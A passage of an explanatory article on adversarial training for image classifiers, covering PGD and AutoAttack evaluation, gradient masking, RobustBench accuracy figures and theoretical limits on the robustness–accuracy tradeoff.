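# The gap between robust and clean accuracy in adversarial training, and whether new architectures could close it

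## What adversarial training is and what its two accuracies measure

Adversarial training teaches a classifier to withstand inputs altered to fool it. Researchers have studied it mostly on image classifiers, where it is the most widely used defence of its kind. At each training step, an attack alters the current images to make the network's answers as wrong as possible, and the network then learns from the altered images with their original labels. A network trained this way resists many attacks that would defeat an ordinary one, but it still gives far fewer right answers under attack than on unaltered images. It also usually does somewhat worse on unaltered images than an ordinary network.

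The altered inputs are called adversarial examples. In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported that changes too small for a person to notice could make good image classifiers give the wrong label, and that the same altered image often fooled several networks with different designs. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, a simple attack that leaves the digits legible cut one ordinary network's accuracy from 99.2% to 6.4%.

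An alteration counts only if it is small, and the limit on its size is called the perturbation budget, written ε. Much of this work uses CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Each image is 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, which makes 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1. An ℓ∞ ("L-infinity") budget limits the change to each number separately. With ε = 8/255, the attacker may change all 3,072 numbers, but none by more than 8 of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary digital image. An ℓ2 budget limits the total length of the change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. If the limit is 0.5, for example, the attacker can change a single number by half the brightness range or change every number by about 2.3 steps. An attack that changes every number by the full 8/255 has an ℓ2 length of about 1.74, so scores under the two budgets are not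 directly comparable.

Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, adopted these two budgets for the public leaderboard of the same name, along with 4/255 for ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. The budgets are meant to be small enough that the right label should stay the same after any change within them. The leaderboard also assumes an attacker who knows the whole network, including its weights.

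### One step of training

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the aim of adversarial training as one problem nested inside another:

min over θ of E [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here x is an image, y is its label, θ is the network's weights, and S is the set of all changes δ within the budget. The loss L grows as the network gives less probability to the right label, and E is the average over the data. In the inner problem, the attacker looks for the change that raises the loss most, and in the outer problem the trainer looks for weights that keep that worst loss low. Ordinary training uses the same formula without the inner maximum. If the worst loss were close to zero for every image, no permitted change could fool the network, whatever method the attacker used to look for one.

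Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so researchers usually approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD). The attack first moves the image to a random point within the budget. It then computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the image and shifts each of the 3,072 numbers by a fixed amount in the direction that increases the loss. Any number now outside the budget is reset to the nearest permitted value, a step called projection. Suppose a colour value is 100 on the 0–255 scale and the budget is 8, so the permitted range is 92 to 108. If the value starts at 103 and raising it keeps increasing the loss, steps of 2 take it to 105, then 107, then 109, which the projection reduces to 108. After the last step, the trainer updates the weights using the altered image with its original label, as with any other training example. Mądry and colleagues used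 seven steps of size 2 on CIFAR-10. Later work commonly uses ten, which is enough to move a value from one end of its range to the other.

This weight update treats the alteration as fixed, although the worst alteration changes whenever the weights do, so the update is not obviously sound. Danskin's theorem, a classic result in optimisation, implies that the gradient at the true worst case is still a valid direction for lowering the worst-case loss. Its conditions do not strictly hold here, because these networks compute functions with kinks in them and PGD reaches only an approximate maximum, so Mądry and colleagues relied on experiment. They found that the loss on attacked images fell steadily during training. When they restarted the attack from 100,000 random points around single images, the final losses were tightly clustered, which suggested that other gradient-based attacks would not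 find much worse alterations than PGD did. The strength of the training attack also mattered a good deal. Networks that they trained against a one-step attack at a large budget overfitted to that attack and showed no robustness to PGD.

Adversarial training takes more computation than ordinary training. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) counts this computation in forward passes, where one forward pass is the work of running the network once on a batch of images. An ordinary training iteration takes the equivalent of about three: one to get the outputs and two for the backward pass that computes the gradients. Each attack step takes two, since it needs a forward pass and a smaller backward pass that computes gradients for the image only, so ten steps take twenty. The paper's training loss, TRADES, compares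 the network's outputs on the clean and attacked images, so it needs one more pass on the clean images before the attack and six for the final update, which handles twice the usual number of images. The total is 27, nine times as many as in ordinary training. By the same count, the plain objective of Mądry and colleagues would take 23, nearly eight times as many.

### A linear classifier worked by hand

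Why such small changes do so much damage is easiest to see in a classifier with no hidden layers, and Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that much the same thing happens in deep networks. Suppose a classifier multiplies each of the 3,072 numbers in an image by a weight, adds up the products, and answers "cat" if the total is positive and "dog" if it is negative. Let every weight be either +0.01 or −0.01. An attacker who wants to lower the score subtracts 8/255 from each number with a positive weight and adds 8/255 to each number with a negative one. A single such change moves the score by about 0.0003. But all of them push the same way:

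3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255 ≈ 0.96

A cat picture that scored +0.8 now scores −0.16, and the classifier answers "dog".

Random noise of the same size would typically move the score by only about 0.02, because the effects of the individual pixel changes would mostly cancel. (An attack within the ℓ2 budget of 0.5 could move it by up to 0.28, too little to change how this picture is classified.) For the same reason, training on noisy images is a poor substitute for training on attacked ones. Goodfellow and colleagues trained networks on noisy MNIST digits, and the networks still misclassified 86% to 90% of attacked digits, compared with 17.9% for an adversarially trained network.

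Adversarial training of the linear classifier does not even need PGD, since the signs of the weights give the worst change directly. Let y be +1 for a cat and −1 for a dog, and call y times the score the margin, which is positive when the answer is right. Whatever the image, the attacker can lower the margin by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. Training on the worst case is therefore ordinary training with that amount taken off every margin:

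worst-case margin = y(w·x + b) − ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|)

In the example the deduction is 0.96. It resembles the common practice of penalising large weights, but it is subtracted from the margin inside the loss, so it can stop mattering once the margins are large. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that a model unable to reach such margins fits the data worse.

The formula also shows how adversarial training might lower clean accuracy. Suppose that each of the 3,072 numbers is shifted towards the right answer by 0.02 on average. The average margin is then 3,072 × 0.01 × 0.02, or about 0.61, which may be plenty on untouched images. Under attack, each number still adds 0.02 per unit of weight, but the attack subtracts 0.031, so the average margin falls to −0.35. Adversarial training will push those weights towards zero, which discards evidence that was useful on natural images. Researchers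 use the term "non-robust features" for predictive patterns like these that an attack can reverse within its budget. The arithmetic does not prove that deep networks lose clean accuracy for the same reason, but it makes the idea worth testing.

### Measuring robust accuracy

Clean accuracy is simple to measure because it is just the share of unseen test images that the network classifies correctly. For robust accuracy, an image counts only if the network gets it right under every change within the budget, and there are far too many changes to try. Croce and colleagues note that computing the exact figure is NP-hard even for single-layer networks, so no known method stays practical as the problem grows. Evaluators instead attack each image and count those that the network still gets right.

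The resulting figure is an upper limit. A successful attack proves that the network fails on that image, whereas a failed attack may only mean that nobody has found the right change yet. (Some networks come with a figure of the opposite kind, a certified accuracy, which is a proved lower limit.)

PGD alone often overestimates robust accuracy. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) traced this to PGD's fixed step size and the loss it usually maximises. When a network puts nearly all its probability on one label, that loss flattens out and the computed gradient rounds to zero, so the attack has no direction to follow. One published CIFAR-10 model had 79.67% accuracy against an improved PGD with the usual loss, but about 40% against attacks that avoided this problem. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep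 Learning* (2025) attributes the overestimate more generally to maximising a surrogate loss instead of misclassification itself, since a network can still classify a high-loss image correctly.

Croce and Hein's remedy was AutoAttack, a set of four attacks with fixed settings. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one with the usual loss and one with a loss that does not flatten as the network grows confident. The third, FAB, searches for the smallest change that alters the network's answer. The fourth, Square Attack, searches at random without using gradients, with up to 5,000 tries per image. The network gets credit for an image only if all four attacks fail. AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper for all but one of 49 published models, and for 13 of them the drop exceeded ten points. It is now the standard test on RobustBench, which also lists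 any lower figure that another attack has achieved. On established models, AutoAttack's figure tends to be only modestly lower than plain PGD's. For example, *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) reports that an ImageNet classifier from the leaderboard, with a clean accuracy of 75.3%, scored 42.3% under 100 steps of PGD and 38.8% under AutoAttack.

Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, object that a high AutoAttack score may reflect a strong defence or a weak attack, and that the score alone can't distinguish the two. Their own sets of attacks came at least as close to the worst case as AutoAttack on 10 of 13 defences under ℓ∞ budgets and on 12 of 13 under ℓ2. They also object to scoring at a single ε. When they varied it, all ten ImageNet models they ranked moved by at least two places. A difference of a point or two on the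 leaderboard should probably not carry much weight.

### Gradient masking and adaptive attacks

The errors so far are mostly a matter of percentage points, but they become far larger when the defence itself makes the gradients unreliable. In gradient masking, a network looks robust because its gradients mislead the attack, even though changes within the budget can still fool it. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, found three common causes: operations with no usable gradient, randomness that changes the gradient on every run, and very long chains of computation in which the gradient vanishes or explodes. They examined nine defences from that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Seven depended on such effects, and they broke six of those completely and one partly. The adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues did not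 depend on them and kept an accuracy of 47%.

Signs of gradient masking appear when attacks perform in unexpected ways. An attacker with access to the gradients has more information than one without, so an attack that ignores them should not do better. Many small steps should do at least as well as one big step, and every attack should succeed if there is no limit on how much it can change the image. Croce and Hein's results include a clear example. A network with a clean accuracy of 79.28% lost no accuracy under FAB, which follows gradients, but fell to 20.44% under Square Attack, which does not. The network used an unusual activation rule, k-winners-take-all, which passes on only the largest values in each layer and sets the rest to zero. The network's output jumps at the slightest change to the image, so the gradient at any one point is useless a short distance away.

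The full AutoAttack measured that network's robust accuracy at 18.5%, which still overstated the design's robustness. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) tested k-winners-take-all with an adaptive attack, which is designed for a particular defence using knowledge of how it works. They averaged the gradient over 20,000 random shifts of the image to smooth out the jumps. The robust accuracy of an adversarially trained network fell from a claimed 50.0% to 0.16%. Adversarial training with ordinary activations does much better than that, so the new component had destroyed robustness while appearing to add it. Tramèr and colleagues circumvented all thirteen defences they studied, although the inventors of nearly all of them had already tried adaptive attacks. No single strategy worked on all thirteen, so they doubt that anyone can automate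 the design of adaptive attacks.

A later case shows that a standard test can still greatly overestimate robustness. A defence named "ensemble everything everywhere" feeds a network noisy copies of the image at several resolutions and combines predictions from several layers. AutoAttack measured its robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 61.8%. In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) replaced the rule for combining predictions with a simple average, attacked that easier version while averaging over the noise, and tested the altered images on the original defence. Accuracy on their 100 test images fell to about 11%. An earlier version of their report gave too low a figure because a bug allowed changes ten times larger than the permitted size, so attacks need checking too. RobustBench avoids much of this problem by excluding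 randomised classifiers, classifiers with zero gradients, and classifiers that run an optimisation loop for each image, since no standard attack measures their robustness reliably.

Reported robust accuracies for plain adversarially trained networks have held up well. Mądry and colleagues reported 45.8% for theirs, and AutoAttack later measured 44.04%. For an unusual design, including any new architecture claimed to be robust, a reported robust accuracy is weak evidence until someone has tested the network with attacks tailored to that design.

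### Two quantities called "the gap"

"The gap" between robust and clean accuracy can mean either of two differences. The network of Mądry and colleagues reached 95.2% on CIFAR-10 after ordinary training. After adversarial training, it reached 87.3% on untouched images and 45.8% under PGD. The within-model gap is the difference between the adversarially trained network's two scores, 87.3 − 45.8, or 41.5 points. The clean-accuracy drop is the decrease in accuracy on untouched images after adversarial training, 95.2 − 87.3, or 7.9 points.

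Testing a model with a stronger attack widens the gap between its clean and robust accuracy but doesn't change the drop in clean accuracy from adversarial training, which depends on the ordinary model chosen for comparison. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) calculated this drop for 186 leaderboard models because papers on robustness rarely report it. The drop looks larger against the best ordinary model on record than against one with the same or a similar architecture, because robustness researchers often start from weaker architectures. Comparing models with the same or similar architectures better shows the effect of adversarial training itself.

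Closing one of these gaps does not by itself make a classifier good. A classifier that labels every picture "cat" has a within-model gap of zero, but is right on only one CIFAR-10 image in ten. When Mądry and colleagues trained very small networks against PGD, the networks did end up predicting a single class for everything. An ordinary network has no clean-accuracy cost, but it has almost no robust accuracy. Adversarial training does not always reduce clean accuracy. In Goodfellow and colleagues' early experiments on MNIST, it cut the error on unmodified digits from 0.94% to 0.84%, though the task was easy and the one-step attack was weak.

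On CIFAR-10, adversarial training still lowers clean accuracy, and the gap between a single model's clean and robust accuracy also remains, at about 18 points for the most robust network in Bunzel's survey. Mądry and colleagues expected that larger networks and more of the same kind of training would improve their results. Seven years later, after far larger training runs, Bartoldson and colleagues concluded that scale would not be enough and that progress needs both more efficient training algorithms and improved architectures. Better objectives and data should be able to close both gaps with existing designs if the problem is how researchers train these networks, but if the problem is what such networks can learn at all, researchers will have to build a different kind.

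## How large the gap is on the standard benchmarks

On CIFAR-10, the most robust network on record correctly classifies 93.68% of unmodified test images and 73.71% under attack at the 8/255 budget. Bartoldson and colleagues trained it in 2024, and it still ranked first on RobustBench in April 2026. Its within-model gap is about 20 images in every 100, which it classifies correctly until they are attacked. It misclassifies about 6 others even without an attack, and classifies the remaining 74 correctly under all the attacks tried so far.

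RobustBench ranks networks on separate tracks, one for each pairing of dataset and budget. One track uses CIFAR-100, which contains small photographs like those in CIFAR-10 but sorted into 100 classes. The table lists the leader on each track and the lowest robust accuracy that any attack accepted by the leaderboard has produced against it. The ℓ2 and ImageNet rows come from the model list that Croce and colleagues publish with their code.

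| Track | Most robust network | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) | Within-model gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | WideResNet-94-16 (2024) | 93.68 | 73.71 | 19.97 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | WideResNet-70-16 (2023) | 95.54 | 84.97 | 10.57 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | WideResNet-70-16 (2023) | 75.22 | 42.66 | 32.56 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | Swin-L (2023) | 78.62 | 59.68 | 18.94 |

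A WideResNet is a convolutional network, and the numbers in its name give its depth in layers and its width relative to a basic version. Swin-L is a large transformer adapted to images. Both WideResNet-70-16 rows come from *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023), whose networks were trained partly on synthetic images generated by a diffusion model.

The attacker on ImageNet gets only half the ℓ∞ budget allowed on CIFAR-10, so the slightly smaller gap on ImageNet doesn't show that ImageNet is easier to defend.

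The leaderboard also omits some results. Wang (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, reported 71.0% robust accuracy on ImageNet under AutoAttack for a model with a billion parameters trained on a billion images, more than eleven points above the best ImageNet entry in the table.

The records on the two CIFAR datasets seem not to have changed since 2024. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (June 2026) still lists the same leaders for the ℓ∞ tracks. *Model-Free Adversarial Purification via Coarse-To-Fine Tensor Network Representation* (2025) describes a defence that cleans up each image before classifying it, and reports that its best robust accuracy is generally on par with the state of the art. The lack of new records may partly reflect infrequent updates to the leaderboard, RobustBench. At the end of August 2025, the software catalogue Ecosyste.ms showed no change to its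 code since March.

### Why 75% is not the CIFAR-10 record

Bunzel gave a higher figure for CIFAR-10, 75.28%, as recently as July 2026, because VanillaBench ranks models by AutoAttack alone. The top model on each of VanillaBench's four tracks uses an add-on from *MeanSparse* (2024), which replaces a network's internal values with their average when they are close to it. An adaptive attack has since lowered all four scores.

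| Track | Clean accuracy (%) | AutoAttack (%) | Gap (points) | After adaptive attack (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 93.60 | 75.28 | 18.32 | 73.10 | 20.50 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 95.51 | 87.28 | 8.23 | 84.33 | 11.18 |
| CIFAR-100 | 75.13 | 44.78 | 30.35 | 42.25 | 32.88 |
| ImageNet | 78.80 | 62.12 | 16.68 | 58.92 | 19.88 |

The add-on causes mild gradient masking because the gradient is zero wherever the network replaces a value with the average. The adaptive attack used AutoAttack's two versions of PGD, but swapped the flat operation for a smooth substitute when computing the gradient. Athalye and colleagues proposed this remedy in 2018.

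The correction is only two or three points, but it reverses the conclusion about the add-on. The CIFAR-10 version starts from the network of Bartoldson and colleagues, which scores 73.71% without the add-on. The add-on appeared to gain 1.57 points under AutoAttack, but it loses 0.61 points under the adaptive attack. Another CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench loses more, falling from 71.07% to 68.94% with the add-on.

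Something similar happened in 2021 with a design that attached a block based on differential equations to an existing robust network. It scored 71.28% under AutoAttack, which would have been a record by almost five points. Attack images made for the original network lowered the modified network's score to 64.20%, below the original's 66.56%. AutoAttack had automatically flagged the 2021 result as possibly unreliable, but it gave no such warning for MeanSparse. Because AutoAttack can overestimate robustness, RobustBench invites outside researchers to submit adaptive attacks, and its column of best known robust accuracies is safer to quote than the AutoAttack scores.

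### The record since 2017

The record robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the 8/255 budget has risen by almost 30 points. The table lists the best known figures on RobustBench, dated by when each work appeared.

| Year | Training images beyond CIFAR-10's own | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | none | 87.14 | 44.04 | 43.10 |
| 2019 | outside photographs | 89.69 | 59.53 | 30.16 |
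| 2020 | outside photographs | 91.10 | 65.87 | 25.23 |
| 2021 | outside photographs | 92.23 | 66.56 | 25.67 |
| 2023 | 50 million synthetic | 93.25 | 70.69 | 22.56 |
| 2023 | 50 million synthetic | 93.27 | 71.07 | 22.20 |
| 2024 | 300 million synthetic | 93.68 | 73.71 | 19.97 |

Many accounts still give 71% as the state of the art, which is the result of the second of the 2023 entries. That entry ranked first on a copy of the leaderboard, from February 2024 or later, that the security researcher Nicholas Carlini used as a test question for language models. The network of Bartoldson and colleagues has since scored 2.64 points higher.

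Clean accuracy rose along with robust accuracy at every step, so researchers were not gaining robustness by giving up accuracy on unmodified images. Progress in robust accuracy was uneven, with a gain of fifteen points between 2017 and 2019 but less than one between October 2020 and March 2021. No result in 2022 beat the 2021 record.

The size of an advance can also depend on which earlier models a paper compares itself with. *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* reports improvements of 4.58 points on CIFAR-10 and 8.03 on CIFAR-100 over the best earlier models that, like its own, used no outside photographs. Over the best earlier leaderboard entry of any kind, the gains were 4.13 and 5.79 points.

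On CIFAR-100 the gap has not closed at all. The earliest entry, from 2019, has a clean accuracy of 59.23% and a robust accuracy of 28.42%, a gap of 30.81 points. According to RobustBench, the current leader is about 16 points better on clean images and 14 points better under attack, so its gap is slightly wider, at 32.56. It would be a mistake to conclude that nothing has improved. In 2019, attacks spared 48% of the images that the network could classify correctly, and they now spare 57%. (On CIFAR-10 the same share went from 51% to 79%.)

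Progress on ImageNet looks more like progress on CIFAR-10. In the list by Croce and colleagues, a ResNet-50 from 2019 has 62.56% clean and 29.22% robust accuracy, a gap of 33.34 points, while the leading entry now has a gap of 18.94 points. But the newer network is much larger and has a different design, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of better training from that of a better network. Under the ℓ2 budget on CIFAR-10, the gap fell from 21.59 points for the best entry of 2019 to 10.57.

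A model with a wider gap can still be the better choice. MixedNUTS, which blends the outputs of a robust classifier and an ordinary one, has 83.08% clean accuracy and 41.80% robust accuracy on CIFAR-100. Its gap of 41.28 points is almost nine points wider than the leader's, but most users would probably prefer MixedNUTS because its clean accuracy is nearly eight points higher and its robust accuracy is less than one point lower.

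### The cost in clean accuracy

None of these figures shows the drop in clean accuracy from adversarial training. To calculate it, Bunzel compared each defended model with several ordinary ones.

The "best" reference is the highest accuracy listed for the dataset on Papers with Code, a site that collected published results, and the "median" is the middle entry on that list. The same-year reference is the best ordinary model published by the defended model's year. For the same-architecture reference, Bunzel looked up an ordinary network of the same design, or of a related design if nobody had published a figure for the exact one. The table shows how many points, on average, the defended models fall short of each reference.

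| Track (number of models) | Best | Same-year best | Median | Same or related architecture | Same architecture only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ (98) | 12.01 | 11.92 | 11.41 | 7.59 | 7.92 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 (20) | 7.71 | 7.70 | 7.11 | 3.50 | 4.04 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ (38) | 29.47 | 29.40 | 24.34 | 17.47 | 13.96 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ (30) | 17.88 | 17.76 | 9.48 | 8.52 | 8.52 |

The measured loss in clean accuracy for a single network can more than triple depending on which ordinary model it is compared with. One adversarially trained WideResNet-28-10 on the CIFAR-100 track has a clean accuracy of 73.85%. That is 6.90 points below an ordinary WideResNet-28-10 (80.75%), 17.10 below the median ordinary model (90.95%), and 22.23 below the best (96.08%).

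Most of the 22-point gap in this example is between two ordinary networks, and it reflects a better design, more computation and, above all, more data. The best ImageNet score, 91.00%, comes from CoCa, which was pretrained on billions of images from outside ImageNet. Bunzel also calculated the references without models that used extra data, but the best ImageNet score stayed at 91.00%, so the filter evidently failed to exclude CoCa. The filter relies on labels from Papers with Code, which Bunzel warns are imperfect. Using the best model of the same year as the reference changes almost nothing, since the top scores on both CIFAR datasets date from 2020 or earlier.

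The averages also cover every defended model since 2018, including some that nobody would choose now. The largest shortfall in clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, 54.77 points, belongs to a five-layer network whose designers accepted a clean accuracy of 44.73% in exchange for provable robustness. The ten most robust models on that track fall short of the best ordinary model by 5.85 points on average, about half the average for the whole track. The shortfalls of the current leaders are more useful to someone choosing a model today. They trail the best ordinary model by 5.82 points on CIFAR-10 under ℓ∞, 3.96 on CIFAR-10 under ℓ2, 20.86 on CIFAR-100 and 12.38 on ImageNet.

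Adversarial training now causes a much smaller loss of clean accuracy, even with the same architecture. The 2019 entry on CIFAR-100 was a WideResNet-28-10, like the later network in the example. Its clean accuracy was 21.52 points below that of the ordinary version, while the later network's was 6.90 points below. Robust accuracy rose from 28.42% to 39.18% over the same period. The comparison with the ordinary version is not entirely fair, because the later network also trained on 50 million synthetic images and the ordinary version had none. Still, the 2019 results were not the best this architecture could achieve.

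### Why CIFAR-100 looks worst and ℓ2 looks best

CIFAR-100 is harder than CIFAR-10. It has the same number of training images but ten times as many classes, so each class has 500 images instead of 5,000, and many of the classes resemble one another. An attacker can aim for any of 99 wrong classes and often needs only to push an image into a similar one. It makes sense that a robust network would do worse there.

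But using the best ordinary models as the reference exaggerates the difference. Those models lose little in going from 10 classes to 100 (their accuracy falls from 99.50% to 96.08%) because they were first trained on much larger datasets. An ordinary WideResNet-28-10 falls from 96.0% to 80.75%. A defended WideResNet has the same weakness, so part of the gap between it and the best models is not due to robustness.

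The same-architecture average for CIFAR-100, 17.47 points, also appears to contain a mistake. Bunzel puts the top model on that track 20.21 points below its architecture reference. Since the model's clean accuracy is 75.13%, the reference must be 95.34%, which is the VanillaBench figure for the related WideResNet-40-8 on CIFAR-10. No ordinary network of this family comes near 95% on CIFAR-100. The largest gap on the track, 34.48 points, is consistent with the same error. Six networks on the track share the top model's architecture, and if their reference were the WideResNet-28-10's 80.75%, the average would fall to about 15 points. The average over exact matches, 13.96 points, avoids the problem and is the better figure to quote, though it is still the highest of the four tracks.

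Robust models lose little clean accuracy under ℓ2 mainly because the attacker is weak. A network that has to withstand smaller changes can keep more of the patterns that help it on ordinary images. Among the leading models, though, ℓ2 has only a small advantage over ℓ∞. The ten most robust ℓ2 models average 5.70 points below the best ordinary model in clean accuracy, compared with 5.85 points for the ten most robust ℓ∞ models. The ℓ2 track has only 20 models, so its top ten make up half of it.

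Wherever VanillaBench has an exact match for an ℓ2 model, the defended version has lower clean accuracy, by at least 0.84 points. One ℓ2 model without an exact match appears to be 0.40 points more accurate on clean images than its ordinary counterpart. However, that counterpart is again the WideResNet-40-8, which is much smaller than the WideResNet-70-16 it stands in for, and the defended model was also trained on photographs from outside the standard training set.

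### How far to trust the comparisons

Bunzel found an architecture reference for 184 models, but for 94 of them the reference is only a related design. All 30 ImageNet models count as exact matches, compared with 60 of the 156 CIFAR models. Some of the ImageNet matches are still loose, because several of those networks replace the first layers of a standard design and VanillaBench compares them with the unmodified version.

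Even exact matches are uncertain, because two ordinary networks of the same design can differ in accuracy. VanillaBench takes 96.0% as the CIFAR-10 accuracy of an ordinary WideResNet-28-10, while the one on RobustBench scores 94.78% (and 0% under attack). Switching between them changes the estimated loss in clean accuracy by 1.2 points, a large share of a loss of three or four points. Bunzel suggests training ordinary and defended versions under one protocol, which would remove this uncertainty.

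Some captions in VanillaBench contradict its tables. One lists 64% as the highest clean accuracy of any defended CIFAR-10 model, but the tables and the leaderboard both include models above 93%, so only the tables are safe to use. The ordinary CIFAR references use only 20 to 22 entries, so adding or removing one could shift a median. The newest defended model in the comparison dates from 2024. Scores that papers measure themselves also need some care. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* tests on a quarter of the CIFAR images and omits one of AutoAttack's four attacks, and its figures are about half a point higher than the leaderboard's.

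Even perfectly measured scores would not explain the gap, because the record holders differ in too many ways at once. The network that set the 2023 record on CIFAR-10 reached 70.69% robust accuracy, while a smaller network released with it, a WideResNet-28-10, reached 67.31%. The larger network also trained on 50 million synthetic images rather than 20 million, so the 3.38-point difference cannot be credited to size alone. A few pairs of entries are closer to a controlled comparison. Two WideResNet-70-16 networks from the same 2020 paper differ mainly in whether they trained on photographs from outside the dataset. The one without them scored 85.29% clean and 57.14% robust, and the one with them scored 91.10% and 65.87%. The additional data raised both accuracies and narrowed the gap by about three points, to 25.

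The leaderboard also doesn't show how much of the remaining gap can be closed. A perfect score would require the original label to stay correct after every permitted change to an image, but people may no longer agree with that label for some attacked images.

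## Proofs about whether accuracy and robustness must conflict

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed a classification problem and proved that no classifier of any design can be both very accurate and robust on it. If photographs resemble this problem closely enough, no new architecture can eliminate the loss of clean accuracy from adversarial training. Most of the later theory is about whether photographs do resemble it, and about what robustness requires when a classifier with both properties does exist.

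### A problem with no accurate and robust classifier

Each example in the construction has a label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and d + 1 features. The first feature equals y with probability p and −y otherwise. The other d features are weak, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean ηy and standard deviation 1, where η is small. For example, p could be 0.95, d 10,000 and η 0.03. The sign of a single weak feature would then match the label only 51.2% of the time.

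The average of all 10,000 weak features is far more informative. It still has mean 0.03y, but its standard deviation is only 1/√10,000, or 0.01. The mean is therefore three standard deviations on the correct side of zero, and the sign of the average gives the right label 99.9% of the time. An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of ε = 0.06 can subtract 0.06y from every weak feature. This moves the mean to −0.03y, three standard deviations on the wrong side, and accuracy falls to 0.1%. The first feature is always +1 or −1, so a change of 0.06 cannot reverse its sign. A classifier that uses only this feature is right 95% of the time, with or without the attack.

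A change of 0.06 per feature is small compared with noise that has a standard deviation of 1, but over 10,000 features its ℓ2 length is 0.06 × √10,000 = 6, exactly the distance between the centres of the two classes. The attack therefore makes the weak features of one class look like those of the other.

Combining the two kinds of evidence does not help much against attacks. The most accurate classifier for this problem adds them up, and the first feature counts for about a sixth as much as the weak features typically do combined. This classifier is right on 99.95% of clean examples and about 0.6% of attacked ones.

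Tsipras and colleagues proved a limit for every classifier. If the clean accuracy is at least 1 − δ and the budget is at least 2η, then

robust accuracy ≤ δ × p/(1 − p)

The reasoning is easiest to follow for a classifier with 99% clean accuracy. In 5% of examples the first feature is wrong. The classifier errs on at most 1% of all examples, so it must get at least four fifths of that 5% right, and it can only do so by siding with the weak features. The attack puts the other 95% of examples into the same position. Their first feature is right, but their weak features now look exactly like those of the opposite class, so the classifier sides with the weak features again at least 80% of the time and is wrong. It survives the attack on at most 20% of the 95%, which is 19% of all examples. (Errors elsewhere would use up part of the 1% and lower the limit further.)

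For p = 0.95, the formula gives a limit of 19δ. Robust accuracy is then at most 19% when clean accuracy is 99%, and at most 76% when clean accuracy is 96%, matching the values in the paper. At 95% clean accuracy the limit is 95%, and the classifier that uses only the first feature reaches it.

The proof holds for any network, training method or amount of data, so neither a better architecture nor unlimited data would help. Adversarial training can still raise robust accuracy a lot. Tsipras and colleagues showed that a linear classifier gets above 99% clean but below 1% robust accuracy with ordinary training, and 95% on both with adversarial training, which sets the weights on the weak features to zero. The adversarially trained model loses about five points of clean accuracy but has no within-model gap. Real adversarially trained networks have a large within-model gap, so this construction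 can explain at most part of their behavior.

Some evidence suggests that the mechanism is real. Tsipras and colleagues trained linear classifiers to tell handwritten fives from sevens. Ordinary training put weight on pixels that were barely correlated with the label, while adversarial training put none on pixels whose correlation fell below a threshold set by the budget. On CIFAR-10, their ordinary network had a clean accuracy of 92.2%, and adversarial training lowered it to 89.6% at a budget of 2/255, 86.5% at 4/255 and 79.6% at 8/255. The construction predicts this decline because a larger budget makes more features unreliable, but most other explanations would predict it too.

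### Photographs with different labels are far apart

In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) replied that real image datasets lack the overlap between classes that the construction depends on. For each image in four datasets, they measured the ℓ∞ distance to the nearest training image with a different label. The datasets included SVHN, which consists of photographs of house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet, which groups some of ImageNet's classes into a few broad ones.

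| Dataset | Twice the budget (2ε) | Smallest distance between training images | Smallest distance from a test image to a training image |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.2 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.062 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| SVHN | 0.062 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.01 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

The SVHN figure excludes three of 73,257 images because they were either very noisy or duplicates with conflicting labels. Restricted ImageNet needed a similar clean-up. *OCCAM* (2024) later found that differently labelled images in Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, are also typically well separated.

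An attacker can turn two images into the same image only if they are no more than 2ε apart, which is 16 brightness steps on CIFAR-10. Any two CIFAR-10 training images with different labels differ by at least 54 steps in at least one of their 3,072 color values.

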